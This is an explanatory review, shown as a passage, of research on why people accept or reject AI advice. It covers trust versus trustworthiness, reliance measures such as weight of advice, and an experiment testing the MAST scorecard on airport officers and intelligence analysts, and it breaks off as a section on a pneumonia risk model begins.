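# What makes human decision-makers accept or reject an AI's output

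## What it means to accept an AI's output, and which factors are said to matter

Many people now make decisions at work with advice from a computer. A radiologist sees a probability of cancer beside the scan, a weather forecaster sees a predicted storm track, and an intelligence analyst reads a machine's summary of documents that nobody had time to read. The person still decides whether to follow, adjust or ignore the output. Engineers and psychologists first studied this choice in people using autopilots and factory controllers. The same questions now arise with artificial intelligence (AI) built by machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples. Its users usually cannot see how it reaches an answer.

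People rely on automation both too much and too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on automated machinery, describes pilots who left the autopilot in control while it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. It also describes paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so reduced the benefits. Researchers who study AI advice call it over-reliance when a person follows the AI and it is wrong, and under-reliance when a person rejects the AI and it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these errors, uses the terms this way.

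Nine factors recur in writing about why people might accept or reject an AI's output: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, confidence, fairness, accessibility, interactivity and privacy awareness. They come mostly from explainable AI, a field of computer science that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. In this field, an explanation is anything that accompanies an output to show why the system gave it, such as a list of the symptoms that most influenced a diagnosis. In everyday talk, "trusting AI" can refer to what a person does, what the person feels or what the system is like, and the evidence on the nine factors makes little sense unless these are kept separate.

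### Acceptance, trust and trustworthiness

Acceptance means letting an AI's output settle or change a decision. It is a behaviour that an observer can count. Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on a system when being wrong would have bad consequences. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, which is trustworthy if it does what people depend on it to do, regardless of how they feel about it.

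The distinction between attitude and behaviour comes from research on organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, expecting them to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. A supervisor who trusts an employee takes a risk only by acting on that trust, for example by handing over an important account. In this model, people act only if their trust is greater than the risk they perceive, so the same level of trust can lead someone to accept when the stakes are low and refuse when they are high.

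People can also behave as if they trust when they do not. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. An analyst whose office requires the use of an AI tool may be in a similar position. Counting how often people accept an AI's output is therefore a poor way to measure trust. Mayer and colleagues call for measuring trust, which is an attitude, with a survey or something similar, and risk-taking by observing behavior.

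Lee and See applied the distinction to machines. They borrowed a model from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. In this model trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and many things can keep one from leading to the other. An operator may trust a controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect reliance. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), a theoretical paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, keeps the same sequence and adds that trust is only one of the attitudes that can lead someone to use a system.

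The sources disagree about whether trustworthiness depends on the trusting person's perception. Mayer and colleagues name ability, benevolence and integrity as its components, as perceived by the person who trusts. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a property of the machine alone. On this account, a system is trustworthy with respect to a "contract", a stated or unstated commitment about what it will do in a given setting, if it is capable of keeping that contract. Making correct diagnoses is one contract and not discriminating by race is another. People may trust a system that cannot keep its contract, and may distrust one that can.

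Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Trust based on a polished screen layout is therefore unwarranted. The layout may correlate with accuracy, because well-funded projects tend to have both good screens and good models, but trust based on it would survive a collapse in performance. To test whether trust is warranted, researchers can measure it, change how good the system is, either by handicapping it or by replacing it with one that is always right, and then measure trust again. The amount that trust changes shows how much of it was warranted. This test only works if users have some way of noticing the change. If they never learn which outputs were wrong, their trust will stay the same however sensible they are.

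Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trust requires risk, a condition that many experiments don't meet. Asking volunteers whether they trust a model on a trivial task therefore measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. In ERASER, a collection of seven language datasets that researchers use to study explanations, they found only two or three tasks that combined real effort for the reader with real harm from a mistake.

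A decision-maker needs calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the case at hand. Lee and See separate calibration in a narrower sense, the match between a person's trust and the system's capability, from resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Trust that barely changes as the system goes from excellent to poor has low resolution, even if it is about right on average.

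An example from Jacovi and colleagues shows why the individual case matters more than the average. A model answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, which is no better than chance. An explanation then reveals that the model is right more often for one identifiable group of cases than for the rest. Its overall accuracy has not changed, but the user now knows when to rely on it. If the model were always right for one group and always wrong for the other, a user who knew this would never make a mistake.

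### Two lists of reasons for wanting explanations

The nine factors trace back to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which examined why machine-learning researchers kept asking for "interpretable" models without agreeing on what the word meant. Researchers usually judge a model by comparing its predictions with known answers on data held back from training. Lipton concluded that people ask for interpretation when this comparison leaves out something they care about, and identified five such things.

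Lipton noted that writers meant different things by trust. A police department might trust a crime forecast to be accurate but not to correct for racial bias in the records behind it. Trust might also mean being comfortable with handing over control, in which case it matters which cases the model gets wrong. If people also get those cases wrong, handing over control makes the decisions no worse, but if people find them easy, it helps to keep a person watching.

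Causality was the hope that a model's associations would point to causes that scientists could then test. The associations alone are fragile. Lipton observes that a simple model can link vaccination to either higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether the data also record old age, infancy or weak immunity. Transferability concerned the use of a model under changed conditions. For example, loan applicants can raise their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits, which does not improve their ability to repay. Similarly, a model can rate asthma patients with pneumonia as low-risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively.

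Lipton illustrated informativeness with a doctoral student who asks where to submit a paper. An adviser who only names a conference may be right, but the student cannot combine that answer with what they already know. The last aim was fair and ethical decision-making. Courts were already using software to predict who would reoffend, and a high accuracy score was little assurance that the predictions did not discriminate by race. Lipton argued that an explanation would help here only if it made claims that could turn out false and gave the affected person a way to contest them.

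Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, surveyed about 400 works and identified nine goals for explainable AI. These include all five of Lipton's, with trust renamed trustworthiness, and add confidence, accessibility, interactivity and privacy awareness. The survey matched each goal to the people it mainly serves and listed the works that address it.

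| Goal | Main audience | Works listed |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Domain experts; users affected by the model's decisions | 9 |
| Causality | Domain experts; managers and board members; regulators | 7 |
| Transferability | Domain experts; data scientists | 50 |
| Informativeness | Everyone | 111 |
| Confidence | Domain experts; developers; managers; regulators | 15 |
| Fairness | Users affected by the model's decisions; regulators | 14 |
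| Accessibility | Product owners; managers; users affected by the model's decisions | 31 |
| Interactivity | Domain experts; users affected by the model's decisions | 8 |
| Privacy awareness | Users affected by the model's decisions; regulators | 1 |

In Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' classification, a doctor or analyst who uses a model is a domain expert. The paper does not list domain experts under fairness or privacy awareness, which it treats as concerns of regulators and the people affected by a model's decisions. It also does not list them under accessibility, which is odd, since an expert in medicine may know nothing about machine learning. Several authors call trustworthiness the primary aim of an explainable model, yet the paper lists only nine works for it, compared with more than a hundred for informativeness.

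Both lists record reasons for wanting explanations, not measured causes of acceptance. Neither Lipton nor Barredo Arrieta and colleagues ran an experiment that varied one factor and measured how often people followed the AI, and the number of papers that mention a goal is evidence about researchers rather than users. Some factors may well have no effect on acceptance. A user can follow a model whose patterns are not causal, or one that has never worked outside the hospital that trained it, because nothing on the screen reveals the weakness. Causality and transferability would then determine whether accepting the output led to a good decision, but not whether the user accepted it.

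Older research did try to explain acceptance. According to the technology acceptance model, which the information-systems researcher Fred Davis published in 1989, people take up a computer system when they believe it will help them do their job (perceived usefulness) and take little effort to use (perceived ease of use). The model rests on the same chain from belief to behaviour that Lee and See use, and Davis measured its parts with questionnaires, so data can contradict its causal claims. Usefulness overlaps with informativeness, and ease of use with accessibility and perhaps interactivity. Causality, transferability, fairness and privacy awareness have no counterpart in the model. It also explains whether people use a system at all, rather than whether they accept a particular output. A clinician who uses a tool every day still has to decide whether to follow it for each patient.

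### How researchers use the lists now

The goals are still used, mainly as aims for designers. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer*, apply seven of the nine to AI in mobile-phone networks. They leave out accessibility and interactivity, perhaps because such networks act on a model's output in real time, with no person in between. They warn that a model can be explainable and still untrustworthy. In their example, a model's internal activity looked interpretable when researchers mapped it, but the model relied too heavily on signal power and did much worse under realistic conditions.

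*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) turns users' needs into a bank of 112 questions for domain experts, data analysts and data scientists. It defines trustworthiness as "the ability of the system to be trusted by the user". On that definition, a more persuasive screen would make a system more trustworthy. This confuses trust, an attitude of the user, with trustworthiness, a property of the system, which is the confusion Jacovi and colleagues tried to remove.

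Other researchers test the explanations themselves. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) collected 362 publications on ways to score an explanation automatically and sorted them under seven criteria. These include fidelity (the explanation reflects how the model reached its output) and plausibility (it fits what people expect). An explanation can meet either of these criteria without meeting the other. This matters for acceptance because, according to earlier work the paper cites, people tend to believe a prediction more readily when an explanation comes with it, often without examining the explanation. If acceptance rises after a designer adds explanations, their mere presence could therefore be the reason.

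Studies with real users make up less than one per cent of research on explainable AI, according to counts cited in *Explicating the trust process*. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) gathered 100 articles that involved users. These contained 121 studies, 81 of which had fewer than 100 participants. They sorted what the studies measured into six groups. Five consist of subjective judgements, such as how usable or ethical an explanation seems. The sixth covers objective records of whether people engaged with the explanation, which is different from whether they followed the advice.

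The table below describes the nine factors in terms that a decision-maker could ask about and a researcher could check. The tests for fairness and privacy follow *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026). It treats a model as fair if it behaves the same when a protected attribute such as sex or race changes, and as private if it behaves almost the same whether or not any one person's record was in the training data.

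| Factor | Meaning | The decision-maker's question | One way to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Willingness to depend on the system when being wrong would cost something | Am I willing to act on this, and on what grounds? | Change the system's real accuracy and see whether users' trust follows |
| Causality | Whether the relations the system uses are causes, so that they still hold when someone acts on its output | If I act on this, will the pattern behind it still hold? | Compare the predicted effect of an action with the result of a randomised trial |
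| Transferability | Whether the system works on people, places, times or events unlike its training data | Has it worked on cases like mine? | Measure accuracy at a site, or in a year, that the training data did not include |
| Informativeness | How much an output adds that the decision-maker did not know and can use | What do I learn from this? | Compare decisions made with the output and without it |
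| Confidence | How stable and reliable the results are, and whether the system reports correctly how sure it is | When it is this sure, how often is it right? | Check that events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time |
| Fairness | Whether errors and burdens fall acceptably across groups, by a stated measure | Who bears the mistakes? | Compare the rates of false alarms and misses between groups |
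| Accessibility | Whether people without technical training can understand and use the system | Can I use this without a specialist beside me? | Ask untrained users what an output means and mark their answers |
| Interactivity | Whether the user can question, correct or adjust the system or its output | Can I ask why, or change it? | Give the controls to a random half of users and compare their decisions with the others' |
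| Privacy awareness | Whether one can tell what protected information the system has stored or may reveal | Could this expose someone's data? | Retrain without one person's record and see whether the outputs noticeably change |

The fairness row includes the words "by a stated measure" because measures of fairness conflict. Demographic parity requires the model to give favourable outputs at the same rate in every group. Equalised odds, which the test in the table uses, requires equal error rates across groups among people with the same true outcome. Jacovi and colleagues point out that each formula captures a different part of what people mean by fairness, and that no system can satisfy all of them. Most of the tests in the table also examine only the system. To learn whether fairness, for example, affects acceptance, a researcher would have to vary it, or vary what users know about it, and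 then count how often users accept the output.

### Counting acceptance

Psychologists measured the effect of advice long before the adviser was a machine. In what they call the judge-advisor framework, a "judge" receives advice and decides what to do with it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that researchers now apply to AI. The one for numerical estimates is the weight of advice, which needs an estimate from before the advice and another from after it:

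weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a hospital manager expects 40 patients to need a bed next week, the AI's estimate is 60, and the manager settles on 55. The weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.75, because the manager moved three quarters of the way to the AI's estimate. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it scores 1. The score is above 1 if a person overshoots the advice, below 0 if they move away from it, and undefined if their first estimate equals the advice.

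The weight of 0.75 also doesn't show whether changing the estimate was wise, because it doesn't depend on how many patients arrive. If 58 arrive, the change reduced the manager's error from 18 to 3, but if 44 arrive, it increased the error from 4 to 11.

Yes-or-no decisions show the same thing more starkly. In an example with 100 cases, the AI is right in 80. Person A follows 76 of its right answers and 15 of its wrong ones. Person B follows all 80 right answers and 11 wrong ones, so both accept 91 outputs. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong output gives the correct decision. A rejects 5 wrong outputs and B rejects 9, so A decides correctly in 76 + 5 = 81 cases and B in 80 + 9 = 89.

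If an AI gets 80 of 100 outputs right and a person accepts 91 of the 100, including *w* wrong ones, the person makes 91 − *w* correct acceptances and 20 − *w* correct rejections, or 111 − 2*w* correct decisions in total. Because only 80 outputs are right, *w* is at least 11, and it cannot exceed 20. An acceptance rate of 91 per cent can therefore mean anywhere from 71 to 89 correct decisions. A person who accepted every output would make 80.

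The figure of 91 also includes cases in which A and B would have given the AI's answer anyway. To isolate the effect of the advice, researchers record each person's answer before showing the AI's, and look only at cases where the two differ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four results in such cases: the person switches or keeps their answer, and is right or wrong to do so. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for three measures. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Among disagreements where the AI was right, relative AI-reliance is the share in which the person switched. Among those where the AI was wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer.

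Suppose that A and B each initially disagreed with the AI in 30 cases, and that the AI was right in 18 of these and wrong in 12. Suppose also that neither person ever abandoned an answer on which they and the AI had agreed. Each person's first answers would then be right in 74 cases out of 100, and the measures would be as follows.

| Measure | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs accepted | 91 of 100 | 91 of 100 |
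| Switch fraction | 21 of 30 (0.70) | 21 of 30 (0.70) |
| Wrong outputs followed | 15 of 20 (0.75) | 11 of 20 (0.55) |
| Right outputs rejected | 4 of 80 (0.05) | 0 of 80 (0.00) |
| Relative AI-reliance | 14 of 18 (0.78) | 18 of 18 (1.00) |
| Relative self-reliance | 5 of 12 (0.42) | 9 of 12 (0.75) |
| Correct final decisions | 81 of 100 | 89 of 100 |

Even the switch fraction does not distinguish the two people. Only a measure that accounts for whether the AI was right can do that. Relative AI-reliance and relative self-reliance also have to be considered together, because a person who always switches scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and a person who never switches scores the reverse.

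Researchers count over-reliance differently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* counts only cases in which the person was right at first and the AI's wrong advice changed their mind, which happened to A seven times. The broader count of 15 also includes eight cases in which A and the AI made the same mistake independently. The broader count is the one a hospital needs to find out how many of the AI's errors its staff failed to catch, while a psychologist studying the effect of the advice needs the narrower one. Only the broader count is available if nobody recorded the person's first answer.

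All of these measures assume that a person's answer either matches the AI's or doesn't, or is a number that moves towards the AI's. But a person who receives several paragraphs from a language model can keep some sentences and drop others. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) measured reliance on such text by its similarity to the participant's final answer. This is a rough measure, because two people planning a dinner party would both think of inviting guests even without advice. In the first experiment, 200 people planned four events and could ask for a plan written by ChatGPT. In the second, with 300 people, the researchers randomly chose who received one. They had deleted a key step from every AI plan. People who took or relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the text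 thoroughly and missed key information. In the second experiment, receiving the advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

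## Trust and trustworthiness: a scorecard tested on airport officers and intelligence analysts

American intelligence agencies grade their analysts' reports against nine written standards. In 2019 a group of government and industry specialists proposed grading AI systems against the same nine, on the theory that people would trust a system that met them, use it more and work better with it. Researchers later tested this on airport security officers and intelligence analysts, measuring trust, scorecard ratings and the quality of people's work separately. Trust and scorecard ratings clearly rose together, but neither clearly rose with the quality of people's work.

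### Nine standards for human analysts

The standards stem from an intelligence failure in 2002, when the agencies' joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was badly wrong. Congress passed a law to reform the agencies in 2004, and the Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) traces the standards to that law's section on the integrity of analysis. The law also created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. According to the National Intelligence University (2024), the number of standards grew from four to eight and finally to nine under ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 203.

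The table below lists the requirements in ODNI's 2015 directive, *Analytic Standards*, alongside the questions about an AI system in the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST).

| Standard | What an analyst must do | What MAST rates in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods | How well it identifies the sources and methods behind its results |
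| Uncertainty | State how likely the main judgements are, and why | How well it indicates and explains its uncertainty |
| Distinguishing | Separate information from assumptions and judgements | How well it separates its results from the underlying data |
| Analysis of alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations or outcomes | How well it identifies and assesses other plausible results |
| Customer relevance | Address readers' needs and the implications for them | How well it gives users information and insight |
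| Logical argumentation | Support a clear main message with evidence and reasoning | How well it helps users understand how it reached a result |
| Consistency | Explain any change from earlier judgements | How well it shows whether results differ from earlier ones |
| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgements the information allows | How well it does the same |
| Visualisation | Use images where they make a point clearer | How well it does the same |

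Two of these standards overlap with the factors that explainable AI researchers list. Uncertainty overlaps with confidence, and customer relevance overlaps with informativeness. None of the nine standards requires a test of fairness, causality or transferability, although good documentation of the training data might help a reader judge all three.

The directive requires analysts to use "likely" only for a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, and "very likely" only for 80 to 95 per cent. Analysts may also state their confidence in the basis for a judgement, but not in the same sentence as the likelihood, because readers could confuse the two. Confidence is separate from likelihood, so an analyst can have high confidence that an event is unlikely.

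Evaluators rate a report as poor (0), fair (1), good (2) or excellent (3) on every standard except accuracy. The levels for accuracy are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", as van Gelder explains in *The ODNI Rating Scale* (2019). These describe how plainly the analyst committed to a judgement, so a report can do well on all nine standards and still be wrong. Because nobody can yet know whether a new forecast is right, evaluators check that it is clear enough for someone to find out later.

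In February 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that its director had ordered staff to retract or substantially revise 19 reports that fell short of the tradecraft standards and of political independence.

### Scoring a machine

Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021), in *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, adapted a form for evaluating human analysis and kept its scale of 0 to 3. They illustrated the scorecard with existing tools, including ACT, which links chat messages to moving objects in surveillance video, and WATCHMAN, which combines documents, social media and images for analysts. The table below shows what earned different ratings on two of the criteria. The "good" example is a general illustration of a system that summarises reports.

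| Criterion | Rating | What the system offers |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing | 1, fair (ACT) | It has learned to associate keywords with objects, behaviours and events |
| Distinguishing | 2, good (illustration) | Each summary gives the number of reports behind it and links to them; documents describe the data, the model and its purpose |
| Distinguishing | 3, excellent (WATCHMAN) | Analysts can mark their own updates to the AI's results |
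| Analysis of alternatives | 0, poor (ACT) | No alternatives |
| Analysis of alternatives | 3, excellent (WATCHMAN) | The 20 leading assessments |

The nine ratings add up to 17 out of 27 for ACT and 25 for WATCHMAN. Blasch and colleagues call these evaluations notional. They don't treat ACT's zero as a fault, because its users need an answer in real time, too quickly to consider options. The totals hide such differences because they weight every criterion equally. Some critics of the directive would weight them differently. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* objects that relevance to the decision-maker appears only fifth among the nine standards, even though analysis is useless without it.

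Most of the criteria concern what a system discloses, and even the accuracy ratings are not based on an error rate. On accuracy, ACT scored 3 because users can check its timing, likelihood and accuracy by eye, and WATCHMAN scored 2 because it offers some narratives drawn from several kinds of source. A well-documented system that often makes mistakes could therefore score highly. The best argument for the scorecard is that users of such a system would have a better chance of noticing its mistakes, but it would take an experiment to find out whether they do.

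### Two tools, each in two versions

For an experiment reported in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023) built two tools, each with one version made to score high on MAST and another made to score low. They recruited 177 professionals and analysed the results of 169, after removing six very slow and inaccurate officers and losing two analysts to scheduling problems. Each person used one version, assigned at random.

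The 146 airport officers used Facewise, which compares the photograph on an identity document with a second photograph and recommends "same" or "different". Each officer judged 80 pairs, half easy and half hard. Most of the hard pairs came from a database of siblings. Officers gave their own answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. The AI was right on more than 95 per cent of the easy pairs and about 60 per cent of the hard ones. The low version gave only the recommendation. The high version added a certainty score, a warning when certainty was low, a check for expired or altered documents, and a page about the training images and the facial features behind the recommendation.

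The 23 intelligence analysts, from the US Department of Homeland Security, used READIT, which groups and summarises documents. In the low version, analysts could read summaries but not the original documents. The high version included the originals, an explanation of the model and its data, and a chart of topics. Analysts had about an hour to find the cause of a terrorist threat in a fictional city and write a 250-word report. Some documents supported plausible but false explanations. Four researchers compared each report with the known answer.

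To create a sense of risk, the researchers told everyone that a previous officer or analyst had failed at the task and been demoted. After the task, people rated the system on each of the nine criteria, this time from 1 to 4, so totals could range from 9 to 36. They also completed two established trust questionnaires, rating their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. One has 12 statements, including "I can trust the system" and "The system looks deceptive". The other has 15, about how well the system performs, how it works and what it is for.

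The table gives the averages. A *p* value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions had the same effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant when *p* is below 0.05.

| Measure | Officers, high | Officers, low | *p* | Analysts, high | Analysts, low | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 73 | | 11 | 12 | |
| Scorecard total (9–36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | <0.001 | 27.8 | 19.9 | 0.002 |
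| Trust, 12 statements (1–7) | 4.62 | 4.18 | 0.023 | 5.11 | 4.42 | 0.119 |
| Trust, 15 statements (1–7) | 4.26 | 4.00 | 0.188 | 4.57 | 3.73 | 0.135 |
| Perceived risk (1–5) | 2.67 | 3.10 | 0.021 | 2.55 | 3.33 | 0.05 |
| Average response time (seconds) | 13.3 | 11.3 | 0.010 | 274 | 214 | 0.137 |
| Task result | 77% correct | 75% correct | 0.097 | 2.82 | 3.33 | 0.505 |

The high versions clearly earned better scorecard ratings, but the effect on trust was weaker. All four trust averages were higher for the high version, but only the officers' average on the 12 statements differed significantly. Among the analysts, only scores on the longer questionnaire's section about the system's purpose differed significantly (4.09 against 2.77). Scores on the section about performance did not differ significantly in either group.

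Neither group did significantly better work with the high version. The officers took about 18 per cent longer with it, and the analysts' reports were slightly worse on average. The extra information may still have been useful. Judging by the spread of the officers' scores, its true effect on their accuracy could be anything from a loss of about half a percentage point to a gain of about four and a half. For the analysts, the range is so wide that the experiment gives almost no information about the effect on the quality of their reports.

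An AI that is right on 95 per cent of the easy pairs and 60 per cent of the hard ones gets about 78 per cent right overall. The officers had their own training as well as the AI's advice, but they did no better than this with either version of Facewise.

### Why the ratings rose together

Salehi and colleagues support the scorecard largely with a different finding, that people who rated a system highly on MAST also tended to trust it. Among the officers, scorecard totals accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in one trust score and 37 per cent in the other. Among the analysts, the figures were 58 and 61 per cent.

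But the same people gave both sets of ratings in one sitting, after using the system. Someone who enjoyed the task, or who rates everything generously, will rate both highly. The answers on trust, risk, benefit and credibility were so closely related that the researchers could not properly analyse them as separate influences. They had to combine them, so the main result was close to an overall average of people's opinions.

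The random assignment allows a rough check on whether better scorecard ratings produced higher trust, because generous and harsh markers should be about equally common in each group. Among the officers, each extra point on the scorecard went with 0.12 more on the 15-statement trust score. The high version scored 5.5 points more on the scorecard, so trust should have been about 0.66 higher if the better ratings produced the difference. The actual difference was 0.26. The other three trust differences also fell short: 0.44 instead of 0.55 for the officers' other score, and 0.69 and 0.84 instead of 1.03 and 1.26 for the analysts. Chance could explain some of these shortfalls, but they would be expected if part of the link between scorecard ratings and trust came from people's general opinion of the system or their habits in filling in forms.

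The form may also have influenced the answers. Each scorecard question came with a description of the version the person had used. For example, when officers with the low version rated how well it identified its sources, the question came with a statement that it did not name the sources of its images, so a low rating may show only that they had read the statement. If people completed the questionnaires in the order the paper lists them, they also read nine such descriptions just before answering the questions about trust.

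Salehi and colleagues anticipated a related objection, that systems designed to score high on MAST will naturally do so. They reply that users, not the designers, gave the ratings, so the results help to show that the criteria measure what they should. They call this a first step towards wider validation. The analysts' ratings give the reply some support. Analysts rated the two versions almost equally for relevance (3.18 and 3.17), where the descriptions were very similar, but rated the high version much higher for alternatives (2.91 against 1.25), which only that version offered. Users therefore seem to understand the criteria much as the designers do, but this doesn't show that a high-scoring system deserves trust.

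Facewise shows the gap between trust and trustworthiness. The same face-matching algorithm, with the same errors, produced the recommendations in both versions, but officers rated the high version as more accurate (2.82 against 2.42, *p* = 0.005). Jacovi and colleagues proposed testing whether trust is warranted by changing how good a system is and seeing whether trust follows. The Facewise experiment did nearly the reverse by keeping the quality of the recommendations the same and changing what people saw around them. Some measures of trust still rose.

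It would be reasonable for officers to trust Facewise's high version more for its extra services, since it warned them when it was unsure and checked their documents. If the warnings worked, though, officers should also have become better at choosing when to follow the AI. The experiment was well suited to testing this, because officers answered once before seeing the recommendation and again afterwards, but the paper reports only overall accuracy and time. Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine whether trust matched the system's performance. They suggest that the weak algorithm and a lack of variety in the photographs may have prevented a difference in accuracy, and that some analysts may have thought the size of READIT's topic bubbles showed how important a topic was, when it showed how unusual the topic was.

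Later work by the same team makes it harder to treat trust ratings as evidence about a system. *PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) turned the scorecard into a step-by-step design method and described how READIT came about, including an earlier design for monitoring social media. That system had not been built, so 43 people recruited online only watched a narrated demonstration of a mock-up, in either a high or a low version. Those who saw the high version rated it better on eight of the nine criteria and reported more trust than those who saw the low version. The team then dropped the design, partly because it lacked suitable data to build a credible prototype.

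Cohen and colleagues report that, in a closer analysis of face matching, the way people interacted with the AI helped explain when such features led to better decisions. An average difference near zero could therefore mean that the extra information helped some officers and distracted others. If so, a designer would learn more from studying how officers used the certainty score than from raising the scorecard total.

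### Explanation and trust across 90 studies

The high versions combined explanations with many other features, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of explanations on trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. That estimate lets the true effect vary between studies, and assuming a single true effect gave 0.204. A correlation of 0.196 means that explainability and trust share about 4 per cent of their variation (the square of the correlation). Atf and Lewis call the relationship moderate, though by the usual rules of thumb it is closer to small.

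Whether the Facewise experiment fits this estimate depends on which of its results is used. Officers' scorecard totals had a correlation of about 0.56 with their answers to the 12 trust statements. Expressed as a correlation, the effect of receiving the high version instead of the low one was only about 0.19 for those 12 statements and about 0.11 for the 15 statements.

The precision of the combined estimate is somewhat misleading. The 90 studies covered subjects as different as interface design and data governance, and "explainability" meant anything from an interactive dashboard to a simple model that people could read directly. Sixty studies measured trust with surveys, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation, whose results are harder to express as a correlation. Atf and Lewis focused on AI that does not generate text or images, so their result may not hold for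 language models.

A useful explanation should raise trust in a reliable system and lower it in an unreliable one. If explanations raise trust in both, they are persuading people without informing them, so a positive average is not necessarily good. Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", in which a designer selects information to make people trust a system, from "trust empowerment", in which people receive all the relevant information and decide for themselves. Their definition of trust covers both, so the correlation could reflect either.

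Trust may also have little to do with the explanation. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a tool that shows their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed explanation of the calculations, but it had little effect on whether they intended to use the tool. They trusted the tool mainly because researchers, not a profit-seeking company, had made it.

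Newer experiments have also found that explanations raise trust ratings. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) compared three ways of explaining an AI's comments on code. Average trust was 3.99 out of 5 with full explanations and 3.41 with little or no explanation. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model to accompany charts of how another AI had reached its decisions. These explanations raised people's trust and their sense of understanding the AI, and a statistical analysis linked the two increases. However, people who feel they understand a system may still be unable to predict its mistakes.

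### What a trust questionnaire measures

If researchers assign designs at random, a trust questionnaire can show whether a change in design alters how people feel. It can also show what kind of doubt they have. The analysts' low scores for purpose suggest that users of the plain version of READIT were unsure what it was for. A designer could fix that without changing the model.

The result depends on the questionnaire, however. Officers' trust differed significantly on the 12-statement questionnaire but not on the 15-statement one. Salehi and colleagues suspect the wording is responsible, because the shorter questionnaire mixes positive and negative statements while the longer one has only positive ones. Some statements also measure things related to trust rather than trust itself. The longer questionnaire includes one about understanding how the system will help, and an explanation could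 raise scores on it without making anyone more willing to depend on the system. The questionnaire in the code-review study includes "I like using the system for decision making", but a person can like a tool without being willing to act on its advice.

Even a perfect questionnaire would give one score for a whole session. Two officers could both score 4.6, though one trusts Facewise equally on every pair and the other trusts it on easy pairs but doubts it on siblings. The second officer would make better decisions, but only a record of both officers' decisions on each pair would show the difference.

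Few studies measure both people's trust in an AI system and how well they perform with it. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 studies that measured trust, 23 that measured performance, and only two that measured reliance. Just five measured both trust and performance. A hospital therefore has very little evidence on whether trust in a diagnostic tool leads to better diagnoses.

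*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people who watch for cyberattacks on drones, used a fuller design, giving operators a trust questionnaire and logging their decisions before and after they saw the AI's output. Comparing the two can show whether the operators who report the most trust are also the ones who give up correct answers when the AI is wrong.

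## Causality: the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

A doctor's response to a medical prediction can decide whether the patient lives, whereas officers in the face-matching experiment could not change whether two photographs matched. A medical model can therefore predict deaths accurately in old records and still be dangerous to follow. In the best-known example, a 1990s project on pneumonia, researchers rejected their most accurate models because they feared this danger.

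### Fourteen thousand patients

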